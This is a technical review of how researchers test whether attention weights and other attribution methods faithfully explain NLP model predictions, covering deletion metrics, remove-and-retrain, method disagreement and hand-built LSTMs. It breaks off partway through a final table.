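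Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that how people divide joint effects can have practical consequences. Lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit. In one invented case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. An equal split assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

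Crediting each factor with the full effect of removing it would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The same could happen with a film review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful".

Researchers can avoid splitting the joint effect by scoring pairs of words as well as single words, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes. The pair "not bad" would then keep its score of 6. However, an average IMDB review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs. The scores also still depend on what replaces a removed word.

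### Human rationales as the answer key

Researchers can ask people which words justify the label instead of deriving the right answer from the model. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) used such human rationales to train a BiLSTM's attention. The model predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. For example, the rationale in "I respect my collaborator" is "respect". Training penalised attention that differed from an even spread over the rationale.

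On the MPQA corpus, this raised accuracy in classifying sentiment as positive, neutral or negative from 62.4% to 68.7%. It also made the heatmaps more plausible. In about 700 comparisons, crowd workers called the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and ordinary attention 87.9% of the time. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied.

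Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the trained attention identified the word that most influenced the model. They found that word by masking each word in turn and seeing which mask lowered the model's confidence the most. Checking words in descending order of attention weight, they needed 17 words on average to reach it. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the attention, whereas a random ranking would give an expected 0.5. The weights were therefore worse than chance at identifying the most influential word, even though people nearly always found the attention sensible.

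The same training worked much better on GFBF, a corpus about whether one thing helps or harms another. When the model's prediction was correct, the number of words needed to find the most influential one fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and the total attention on words ranked above it fell from 0.78 to 0.10. So human rationales can help make attention more faithful by this measure, but the MPQA result shows that plausible attention need not be faithful.

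Zhong and colleagues suspect that the MPQA rationales were too long and contained redundant words, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". That does not seem enough to explain the result. The rationales averaged somewhat more than four words, so if attention followed them and they contained the most influential word, the search should usually have ended after a handful of words. Unless the trained attention failed to follow the rationales, the most influential word was probably often outside them.

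The test also has a weakness, because it masks only one word at a time. In "not bad" it would select "not", and in a review with two equally decisive words it might select neither. But it depends on the model's outputs, unlike the crowd workers' judgements.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness. They want to explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones, and human labels reflect what people think a model *should* do. A human rationale is also the same for every model that classifies the text, so it cannot be the ground truth for two LSTMs that rely on different words to reach the same label.

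### Agreement with another method

Comparing attention with a second explanation method avoids relying on human opinion, but it assumes that the second method is right. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues examined this assumption by measuring how well five newer methods agreed with one another: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods from the SHAP family, which approximates Shapley values. They applied the methods to 500 test examples from each of five datasets and computed Kendall's τ between the resulting word rankings.

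In the BiLSTM, the newer methods had an average correlation of 0.35 with one another and 0.18 with attention. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, they correlated less with one another (0.09) than with attention (0.16). Across both models, the averages were 0.22 between the newer methods and 0.17 with attention.

The table gives some of the results for the BiLSTM.

| Dataset | Attention and LIME | Integrated gradients and LIME | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT |
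|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| SNLI | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MultiNLI | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Quora question pairs | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

If LIME were the ground truth, attention would be a much worse explanation than integrated gradients on SST but a slightly better one on SNLI. If DeepLIFT were the ground truth, integrated gradients would do very well on SST and poorly on SNLI. Some of the disagreement between methods may arise because Kendall's τ is sensitive to the order of unimportant words, but that doesn't help a researcher choose one of them as the standard.

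High agreement does not prove that two methods are right either. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both compare the text with a baseline input, and Neely and colleagues used the same padding symbol for every method that needed one. The agreement of 0.87 on SST may partly reflect this shared baseline. Neely and colleagues think methods with mostly unrelated algorithms are unlikely to make the same mistakes, but they draw no conclusion from agreement if many different rankings can be faithful.

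They describe two ways to interpret the low correlations. If there is one ideal ranking of the words, at most one of the methods they tested is desirable, and the correlations can't be used to identify it. If several rankings can be equally valid, disagreement with another method is not evidence that attention is unfaithful. The "not bad" example favours the second interpretation, but it also shows that two valid rankings can put different words first, so users need to know which question a ranking answers before they can learn anything from it.

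Tests of faithfulness contradict one another, so using several does not make up for the missing ground truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that score input features, cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. The review recommends that researchers use several metrics and report where they disagree. This would stop researchers from choosing whichever metric favours their method, but they would still not know which metric to trust.

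### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers were testing faithfulness without a shared formal definition. They identified three assumptions behind the existing tests but did not endorse them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If this assumption holds, an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models that copied a model's predictions but used different attention weights. These adversaries are evidence that attention is unfaithful only if the model assumption holds.

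The assumption fails in some simple cases. Suppose every review contains exactly nine opinion words. One model counts the positive words and predicts a positive label if there are at least five. Another counts the negative words and predicts a positive label if there are at most four. The two models agree on every review but rely on different words, so faithful heatmaps of them should differ.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation is therefore unfaithful if it changes a lot when the text and the prediction hardly change. Jacovi and Goldberg count Jain and Wallace's search for alternative heatmaps as a use of this assumption. They note that the assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, since a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. It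 is also hard to test on text, where the smallest possible change is a whole word.

This assumption can fail when a model switches between pieces of evidence. Suppose a model uses only the strongest word in a review, and "gripping" scores 2.0 while "funny" scores 2.1, so the prediction comes from "funny". Replacing "gripping" with "enthralling", which scores 2.2, would raise the output by only 0.1, but the prediction would then come from "enthralling", so a faithful explanation should change abruptly.

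The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps depend on this assumption, and so do tests that erase the highlighted words and check whether the prediction changes. "Not bad" violates it, because the effect of "bad" is −3 without "not" and 3 with it. A heatmap gives "bad" a single colour, so it cannot show that the word's effect depends on another word.

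### Degrees of faithfulness

No method satisfies these assumptions everywhere, so researchers can nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep using such counterexamples to show that methods are unfaithful. They argue that because an explanation is an approximation, it loses information and must deviate from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is and whether that is enough for it to be useful.

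An explanation can leave out information about a model and still be true. For example, "the prediction would change without this word" omits nearly everything about an LSTM but may be exactly right. Explanations must deviate from the model's reasoning only if a faithful explanation has to reproduce all of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg's practical proposal does not depend on that argument. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, because a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They also suggest grading it by input, so that people could trust the explanations of some texts even if the method fails on others. The Diabetes results fit the second suggestion well, since changing the attention weights affected positive predictions much more than negative ones.

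Grading faithfulness by degree still requires a scale. On 20 Newsgroups, one study found almost no agreement between attention and gradients using Kendall's τ, while another found fairly strong agreement using Pearson's correlation, though the two studies used slightly different models. Calling attention "partly faithful" on this dataset would not settle which figure is the right grade. Jacovi and Goldberg leave it to other researchers to formally define their graded criteria.

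Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to apply the same tests to models that developers describe as inherently interpretable. People once put attention in that category because it was part of the model, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the label is only a claim until someone tests it.

### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention is explanation depends on how one defines explanation. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of a decision that need not be faithful. They also cite Mark Riedl, who compares such explanations to the stories people tell to justify their past actions, which can be valuable without accurately describing what the brain did. By this standard, attention succeeds if people find the heatmaps convincing.

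They also point out that attention makes a model partly transparent because it exposes an easily understood weighting of the hidden states. That is true of the hidden states, but a heatmap presents the weights as applying to words.

The plausible-story definition makes explanations much easier to evaluate, but only by dropping the requirement that they be faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues give examples of users who need more than a convincing story. A doctor may need to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer correcting an error needs to find the feature that caused it, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could send them to the wrong part of the model.

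The rules for credit refusals are even less compatible with the weaker definition. The official guidance requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The requirement is partly meant to discourage discrimination. If plausibility were enough, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and report a convincing, innocent reason instead.

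Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that some people need this stricter kind of explanation. Their point about definitions is a defense for researchers who used attention only to produce plausible rationales, but not for anyone who presents a heatmap as the model's actual reason.

### Conflicting criteria

People who agree that an explanation must be faithful can still disagree about which explanation is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three published criteria with a small example. A model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features, which we can think of as words. Removing word 1 alone lowers the score by 12, word 2 by 3, word 3 by 2, and word 4 by 1.

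*Infidelity* is the average squared difference between a word's importance score and the effect of removing that word. *Sufficiency* measures how far the model's score falls when only the two words with the highest importance scores remain, and *comprehensiveness* measures how far it falls when those two are removed.

| Importance scores for words 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
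|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single word, but its top two words alone produce a model score of only 1. Adding a word to this model's input never lowers its score, so the example does not need a word like "not" that reverses the effect of another.

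Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". A faithful explanation must be accurate, but accuracy can be judged only against a definite claim. A heatmap could mean that the darkest words are enough for the prediction, that the prediction depends on them, or that the scores predict what happens when each word changes. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight criteria and find that these differ in which altered inputs they use, which model responses they count as support for the explanation, and how they combine the results.

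They therefore want researchers to justify a criterion by the purpose of the explanation. They test this on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit notices. A notice should tell applicants where they fell short, so it makes sense to compare them with someone who only just qualified. But this purpose does not settle how to divide joint effects. Shapley values avoid counting the same effect twice, while the effects of single corrections may be more useful to an applicant. Even with detailed rules and a clear use, the "not bad" problem remains.

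This account only partly fits the dispute over LSTM attention. Shanklin and colleagues consider criteria that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, but attention is a step inside the model. Serrano and Smith tested it by erasing hidden states, and others by removing words. If one person thinks faithfulness concerns the internal calculation and another thinks it concerns responses to changed texts, they disagree about more than an unspecified detail. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rival conceptions could exist, although they do not find any among the criteria they study.

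Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, looked for evidence about which metrics work, using the written explanations of large language models rather than attention or LSTMs. In one task, they edited a model so that it would treat Rihanna as a researcher and therefore answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" A second version would give the same answer because it treated her as a lawyer. An explanation that mentions research should be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, so a good metric should score it higher for the first.

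They tested seven metrics on four tasks and two models, and measured how often each metric gave the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would score 0.50, and no metric was significantly better than that on every task with both models. One metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how much its prediction changes. On the fact-checking task, it scored 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other. The most reliable metric, which rewords the reasoning, scored between 0.51 and 0.61 in all eight combinations of task and model, but only five of these scores were significantly better than guessing.

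Some of the lowest scores exaggerate how poorly the metrics perform. One metric scored 0 in every case, but its output is only yes or no, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. It probably gave both explanations the same output in most cases, rather than systematically favouring the unfaithful one. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes-or-no outputs with continuous scores in four other metrics, the results improved on every task.

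The evaluation also depends on whether the changes to the models worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries. The low rate may mean that the change did not make the model rely on the intended reason, in which case the explanation they had labelled faithful was actually unfaithful.

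## What do tests that delete words measure?

Without true importance scores, researchers most often test an explanation by deleting the words it ranks highest and running the model again. If the model relied on those words, it should become less confident in its prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into two scores that many later studies adopted. It is a benchmark of seven English-language datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label.

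### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a model gives text $x$ the probability $m(x)_j$ for its predicted class $j$, and an explanation selects the words $r$. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls when the experimenter deletes the selected words. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the experimenter keeps only those words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

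A high comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency has a confusing name, because a *low* value means that the selected words were enough.

We can compute both for the earlier example, in which a forward-only LSTM reads "what a waste" followed by a full stop and predicts a negative label with probability 0.93. Attention ranks the full stop first and "waste" second, while leave-one-out importance ranks "waste" first because all the evidence comes from that word. Suppose "waste" alone has a logit of −2.9 and any text without it has a logit of 0.

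| Ranking | Top word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | full stop | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Leave-one-out | waste | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.02 |

The second ranking does better on both scores. But for a single word, comprehensiveness is the same as leave-one-out importance, so no other ranking could have beaten it on comprehensiveness. Erasing hidden states instead of words would favour attention, because removing the state at the full stop lowers the probability by 0.12, while removing the state at "waste" lowers it by less than 0.01.

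An explanation can also do well on one score and poorly on the other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for the prediction, an explanation that selects only "superb" has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is poor.

Attention gives every word a weight, so the experimenter has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues either delete the average number of words that people marked in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Such an average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Averaging can hide a mistake about the top word. Deleting all four tokens of the example one by one gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.35 for attention and 0.43 for leave-one-out importance. The gap is small because "waste" is gone by the second deletion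 under both rankings.

### ERASER's results for LSTM attention

DeYoung and colleagues tested the attention of a bidirectional LSTM that took its word vectors from BERT. For Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose documents were too long for BERT, they used ordinary word embeddings. The table gives AOPC scores for attention, gradients, LIME and a random ranking, in that order.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
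|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / 0.046 / 0.006 / −0.001 | −0.023 / −0.138 / −0.128 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.028 / 0.000 | 0.022 / 0.031 / −0.154 / 0.005 |
| Movies | 0.129 / 0.142 / 0.187 / 0.058 | 0.097 / 0.112 / 0.093 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.037 / 0.059 / 0.212 / 0.034 | 0.122 / 0.136 / 0.014 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.077 / 0.213 / 0.029 | 0.052 / 0.064 / −0.079 / 0.081 |
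| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 / 0.124 / 0.223 / 0.072 | 0.217 / 0.226 / 0.143 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (SNLI with marked evidence) | 0.105 / 0.180 / 0.437 / 0.081 | 0.583 / 0.472 / 0.389 / 0.487 |

Attention had lower comprehensiveness than gradients on every dataset and was far above the random ranking only on Movies. DeYoung and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier evidence against attention. They don't discuss attention's slightly better sufficiency than gradients on five of the seven datasets. These models also differ from the BiLSTMs in the dispute, because BERT mixes information between words before the LSTM mixes it again.

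LIME did best on most datasets, but the test favors it, because LIME also gets its scores from predictions on texts with words blanked out. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the standing criticisms of deletion scores: each score is a kind of explanation method, so a good result may show only that two methods are similar.

Deletion scores can also miss an error in the direction of a word's effect. Liu and colleagues studied a transformer that answers questions about images. They sorted its explanations by how often the top-ranked input had the opposite effect to the one indicated. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were nearly the same at every level of error. They suspect this is because computing the scores involves removing many inputs at once, so the other inputs can hide a mistake about the top-ranked one.

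### Why a damaged text is a problem

Deleting words can leave fragments, such as "what a" followed by a full stop, that were absent from the training data of an LSTM trained on complete sentences. If the LSTM's output changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how large this problem can be for images. Their classifier recognised 76.68% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. After they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with a uniform colour, it recognised 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had survived, so the original classifier must have failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

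They also built artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless inputs, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12.

Comparing an explanation with a random ranking controls for some of the damage, since random deletion also produces strange texts. But removing a review's adjectives damages it differently from removing the same number of articles and prepositions, and the two may disrupt an LSTM's predictions to different degrees. Averaging over several ways of removing a word, as Liu and colleagues did, makes the result depend less on any one kind of damage, but the damaged texts are still unlike those the LSTM was trained on.

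### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and use the explanation method to rank the inputs in every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
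4. Repeat for other shares, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

Because the new model is trained on altered examples, the ones it is tested on resemble its training data. When Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to image classifiers, the basic gradient method, integrated gradients and a third common method did no better than a random ranking.

However, after retraining, the experimenter measures the accuracy of a different model. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "10/10", and the original LSTM used only "10/10". A faithful explanation highlights only "10/10". After the experimenter removes "10/10" and retrains, the new LSTM learns to use "superb" and is just as accurate, so the explanation appears to have failed. If an unfaithful explanation highlighted both words, removing them would lower the accuracy, and the explanation would appear to succeed.

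Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundancy, but reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. This is only a presumption, because in the example removing both words would lower accuracy even though the original LSTM ignored one of them.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an explanation with no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that has such information. In their proof, each example has two inputs, both set by coin flips, and the label always equals the first input. One explanation method highlights whichever input a given model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another highlights the first input regardless of the model. Removing the first input removes all information about the label, so the method that always highlights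 it gets the better score.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They blurred the importance maps of image classifiers, which cannot add information about the classifier, and compared the average ROAR results. One kind of blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, probably because blurring makes the removed pixels form solid patches. When half of each picture was removed at random, retrained classifiers for bird species reached 71% accuracy if the removed pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. They tested only images, so we don't know whether rankings that remove whole phrases have the same advantage in text.

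### Recursive retraining and BiLSTM attention

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve the redundancy problem. They replace the 10% of each text's tokens ranked most important with a mask symbol, which keeps the text the same length, and train a new model. They then recompute the explanations from the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat until every token is masked.

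For example, the first explanation of "The movie is great. I really liked it" may highlight only "great". Once "great" is removed, a new model has to use "liked", so a faithful explanation of that model highlights "liked" and the next round removes it. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, the recursive procedure gave the same result as removing the four informative inputs first, and ordinary ROAR did worse.

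Madsen and colleagues applied the procedure to Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM with additive attention on eight of the original datasets, with five random seeds for each. They summarise the results in one score, the relative area between curves (RACU):

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the explanation's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with all words masked}}$$

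Each curve plots performance against the share of masked words. Suppose that, on average, random masking leaves performance 20 points above the fully masked level, and masking by attention leaves it 5 points lower than random masking. Attention then scores 5/20, or 25%. A random order scores 0, and a negative score means the explanation did worse than random.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
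|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention did better than a random order on all eight datasets, but only narrowly on Anemia, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 15.5. Its average was higher than the plain gradient's on every dataset and the highest of the four methods on five. Many of the intervals overlap, but attention was clearly ahead on SNLI and clearly behind integrated gradients on SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, that no method is consistently best, and that developers should test the methods on their own task and model.

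This is the most favourable result for LSTM attention among the deletion tests, and it conflicts with the others. In ERASER, attention scored lower than gradients on comprehensiveness for e-SNLI, which uses the same sentence pairs as SNLI. Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete more words to flip an ordinary BiLSTM's decisions when they ranked words by attention than when they ranked them by gradients. The studies also differ in their models and in how they compute gradients, so we can't attribute the reversal to retraining alone.

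Part of attention's lead may come from a flaw that Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. They compute the gradients for the correct label. If "bad" counts as important only for the negative label, they mask it in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. The next model can learn that reviews that still contain "bad" are positive, which raises its accuracy and lowers the explanation's score. Attention weights don't depend on which label the experimenter wants to explain, so masking by attention can't reveal the label in this way. Leakage from the gradient methods could explain the negative scores on SNLI, although Madsen and colleagues report leakage on that dataset only for ordinary ROAR.

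The effect behind the SNLI scores is also small. Madsen and colleagues masked only the premise, and the BiLSTM still scored 67% with every premise word masked, compared with 78% on complete texts. Attention's score of 36.5 is a share of the losses within that 11-point range.

The test is also coarse on long texts. One round on a Diabetes summary masks more than 200 tokens, so the main result provides little evidence about the few darkest words in a heatmap. In another experiment, Madsen and colleagues masked up to ten tokens, one at a time, and still found attention faithful on Diabetes, IMDB and bAbI.

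Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that retraining evaluates a type of model, not a particular one. A hospital with one trained LSTM would learn how well attention works on average for LSTMs trained on its data. Any ranking that finds words useful for the task also scores well on the test. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already shown that LSTM attention finds such words when they used the weights to guide a simpler model. Madsen and colleagues' results strengthen that finding, but they are weaker evidence about what a given LSTM relied on.

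*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a way to keep the recursive masking without the retraining. Developers fine-tune the model on texts with some words masked, so it learns to handle missing words. The experimenter can then mask a text step by step and run the same model each time, while a separate check detects masked texts that no longer resemble the training data. This tests the model that made the prediction, and it works on a single text. The method was designed for masked language models. A developer could also train a BiLSTM on masked texts, but the LSTMs in the dispute had no such training.

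### Comparing scores between models

Deletion scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that add up four weighted inputs. The first has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If every input is 1, both models output 1, and the weights are perfectly faithful importance scores. Yet removing the inputs one at a time gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

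Interactions between words also affect comprehensiveness. In a third model, either input of a pair is enough to produce the pair's effect, and in a fourth, both are necessary. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and found that the average ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the third model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the fourth. The worst explanation of the fourth model therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best explanation of the third.

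Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

In the "waste" example, the average comprehensiveness can range from 0.10 to 0.43. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 changes attention's score from 0.35 to 0.77 and the score for leave-one-out importance from 0.43 to 1.

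Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. Keeping five takes about 160,000 model runs for an average IMDB review and about 24 million for an average Diabetes summary, which has 2,207 tokens by Madsen and colleagues' count.

The tests covered 12 transformers and five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising the scores often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within a model. For comprehensiveness on AG News, Kendall's τ between the raw and normalised rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

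If LSTMs behave similarly, ERASER's comparison of attention with gradients should mostly hold, because both scores come from the same model. The evidence that retrained LSTMs have more faithful attention is less secure. Mohankumar and colleagues' Diversity LSTM and Chrysostomou and Aletras's word scores both reduced the number of deletions needed to flip a decision. Edin and colleagues suspect that counting deletions before a flip has the same weakness as AOPC, since a model that relies on fewer words flips sooner even if the explanations are no better. Neither retraining study measured how much of its improvement came from this effect.

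Madsen and colleagues' score corrects for random masking and for performance without any words, but not for the best possible order of removal. Attention's scores of 66.5 on Diabetes and 7.6 on Anemia therefore don't show that it is far more faithful on Diabetes. All four methods scored below 8 on Anemia. They may all have missed the important words, or these summaries may contain so much repeated evidence that no order would have done much better. To find out which, an experimenter would have to train new models for every candidate order.

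## Can a ground truth be built?

Researchers can test an explanation without deletion scores if they know in advance what the model relies on. They can write the model's weights by hand, so they know every step of the calculation. Or they can add a feature to the training data that determines the label, then check that the model uses it. Of the six main studies discussed here, only two tested attention weights, and only one of those used a BiLSTM. The other four tested gradients, leave-one-out importance and similar methods. They matter to the dispute because researchers had used such methods to judge attention.

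### An LSTM with weights written by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs without any training. The simplest reads a string of a's and b's and answers True if there are more a's than b's. It has one hidden unit, and Hao fixed all its gates very close to 1, so the memory never fades and new content always enters in full:

$$\hat{c}_t = \begin{cases} +v & \text{for a}\\ -v & \text{for b}\end{cases}, \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + \hat{c}_t, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t), \qquad v = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$$

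The memory is a running count of a's minus b's, in steps of 0.46. The last hidden state is the score for True, and the score for False is always about 0.2. The string "aaabb" gives these values:

| Letter | a | a | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Hidden state | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The final state of 0.43 exceeds 0.2, so the answer is True. After "aabb" the memory is back at 0 and the answer is False.

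Hao expected a correct heatmap for True to score every "a" positively and every "b" negatively, by about the same amount. Occlusion, one of the methods tested, replaces a letter's input vector with zeros. Occluding an "a" in "aaabb" lowers the final state from 0.43 to 0, so each "a" scores 0.43. Occluding a "b" raises the state to 0.73, so each "b" scores −0.30. Gradient × input gives 0.32 and −0.32, which matches the expectation exactly.

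The plain gradient gave every letter a score of 0 because Hao added the derivatives for the input vector's two entries, 0.32 for a and −0.32 for b, and they cancelled. Adding their absolute values would have given every letter the same positive score, so the zeros are weaker evidence against the method than they seem.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing the score among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In "aabbb", it assigned credit only to the last b, because the memory is 0 after "aabb" and no score passes back to the earlier letters. Hao tested this explanation by moving the gates slightly away from 1. LRP assigned no credit to balanced beginnings like "aabb" in 22.0% of test strings with one setting and in 99.8% with another. Both networks classified every test string correctly, and their gates differed by less than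 0.001.

None of Hao's networks has an attention layer, but we can add one to the counting network. If this layer puts all its weight on the last hidden state, the output stays the same. A heatmap of "aaabb" would then highlight the final b, which counts against the answer True. The heatmap would correctly show that the output layer uses only the last state, but it would misidentify which letters produced the answer.

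### Known weights, disputed heatmaps

In another of Hao's tasks, the answer is True if the string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a somewhere before a b. Hao wrote two networks for this task that give the same answer for every string. One keeps seven counters, and the other simulates a simple machine that moves to a new state after each letter and clears its old memory.

For "aacb", Hao expected a heatmap to highlight both a's and the b. In the counter network, occluding either a changes nothing because the other is still there, so occlusion gives both a's a score of 0. Hao counts this as an error, but the scores correctly reflect the effect of removing one letter. Even when every weight is known, someone has to decide how to divide credit between letters that can replace each other.

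The two networks also received very different heatmaps. Hao removed letters in order of their scores until no valid pair was left. This meant removing 42.7% of an average string in the best possible order and 96.1% in a random order. With integrated gradients, it meant removing 47.5% on the counter network, close to the best order, but 94.9% on the other network. Strange inputs can't explain this failure, since any string of letters is valid for this task.

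Occlusion did better on the second network, with 52.6%, but its scores there come from an odd side effect of replacing a letter with a vector of zeros. The zeros reset the network's memory to its starting state, so occluding one letter also removes the effect of everything before it. In an LSTM, replacing a word with zeros is therefore not always equivalent to removing it.

Hao points out that nobody knows which kind of calculation a *trained* LSTM performs, so nobody can tell whether a given explanation method suits it.

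### Adding and subtracting

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs on tasks with a known formula. Each input sequence contains random numbers, two of which are marked by their place in the input vector. The LSTM, which again has one hidden unit, has to add the two marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001 on new sequences. An explanation should therefore give all the credit to the two marked numbers, and in subtraction the second number's score should fall as the number grows.

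The table gives the average share of the credit that went to the two marked numbers and, for subtraction, the correlation between the second number and its score, all as percentages. The version of LRP shown gives no credit to the gates. Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's state into a part that comes from the chosen input and a remainder.

| Method | Credit on marked numbers, addition | Credit on marked numbers, subtraction | Correlation for the second number, subtraction (ideal: −100) |
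|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.7 | 98.3 | −98.8 |
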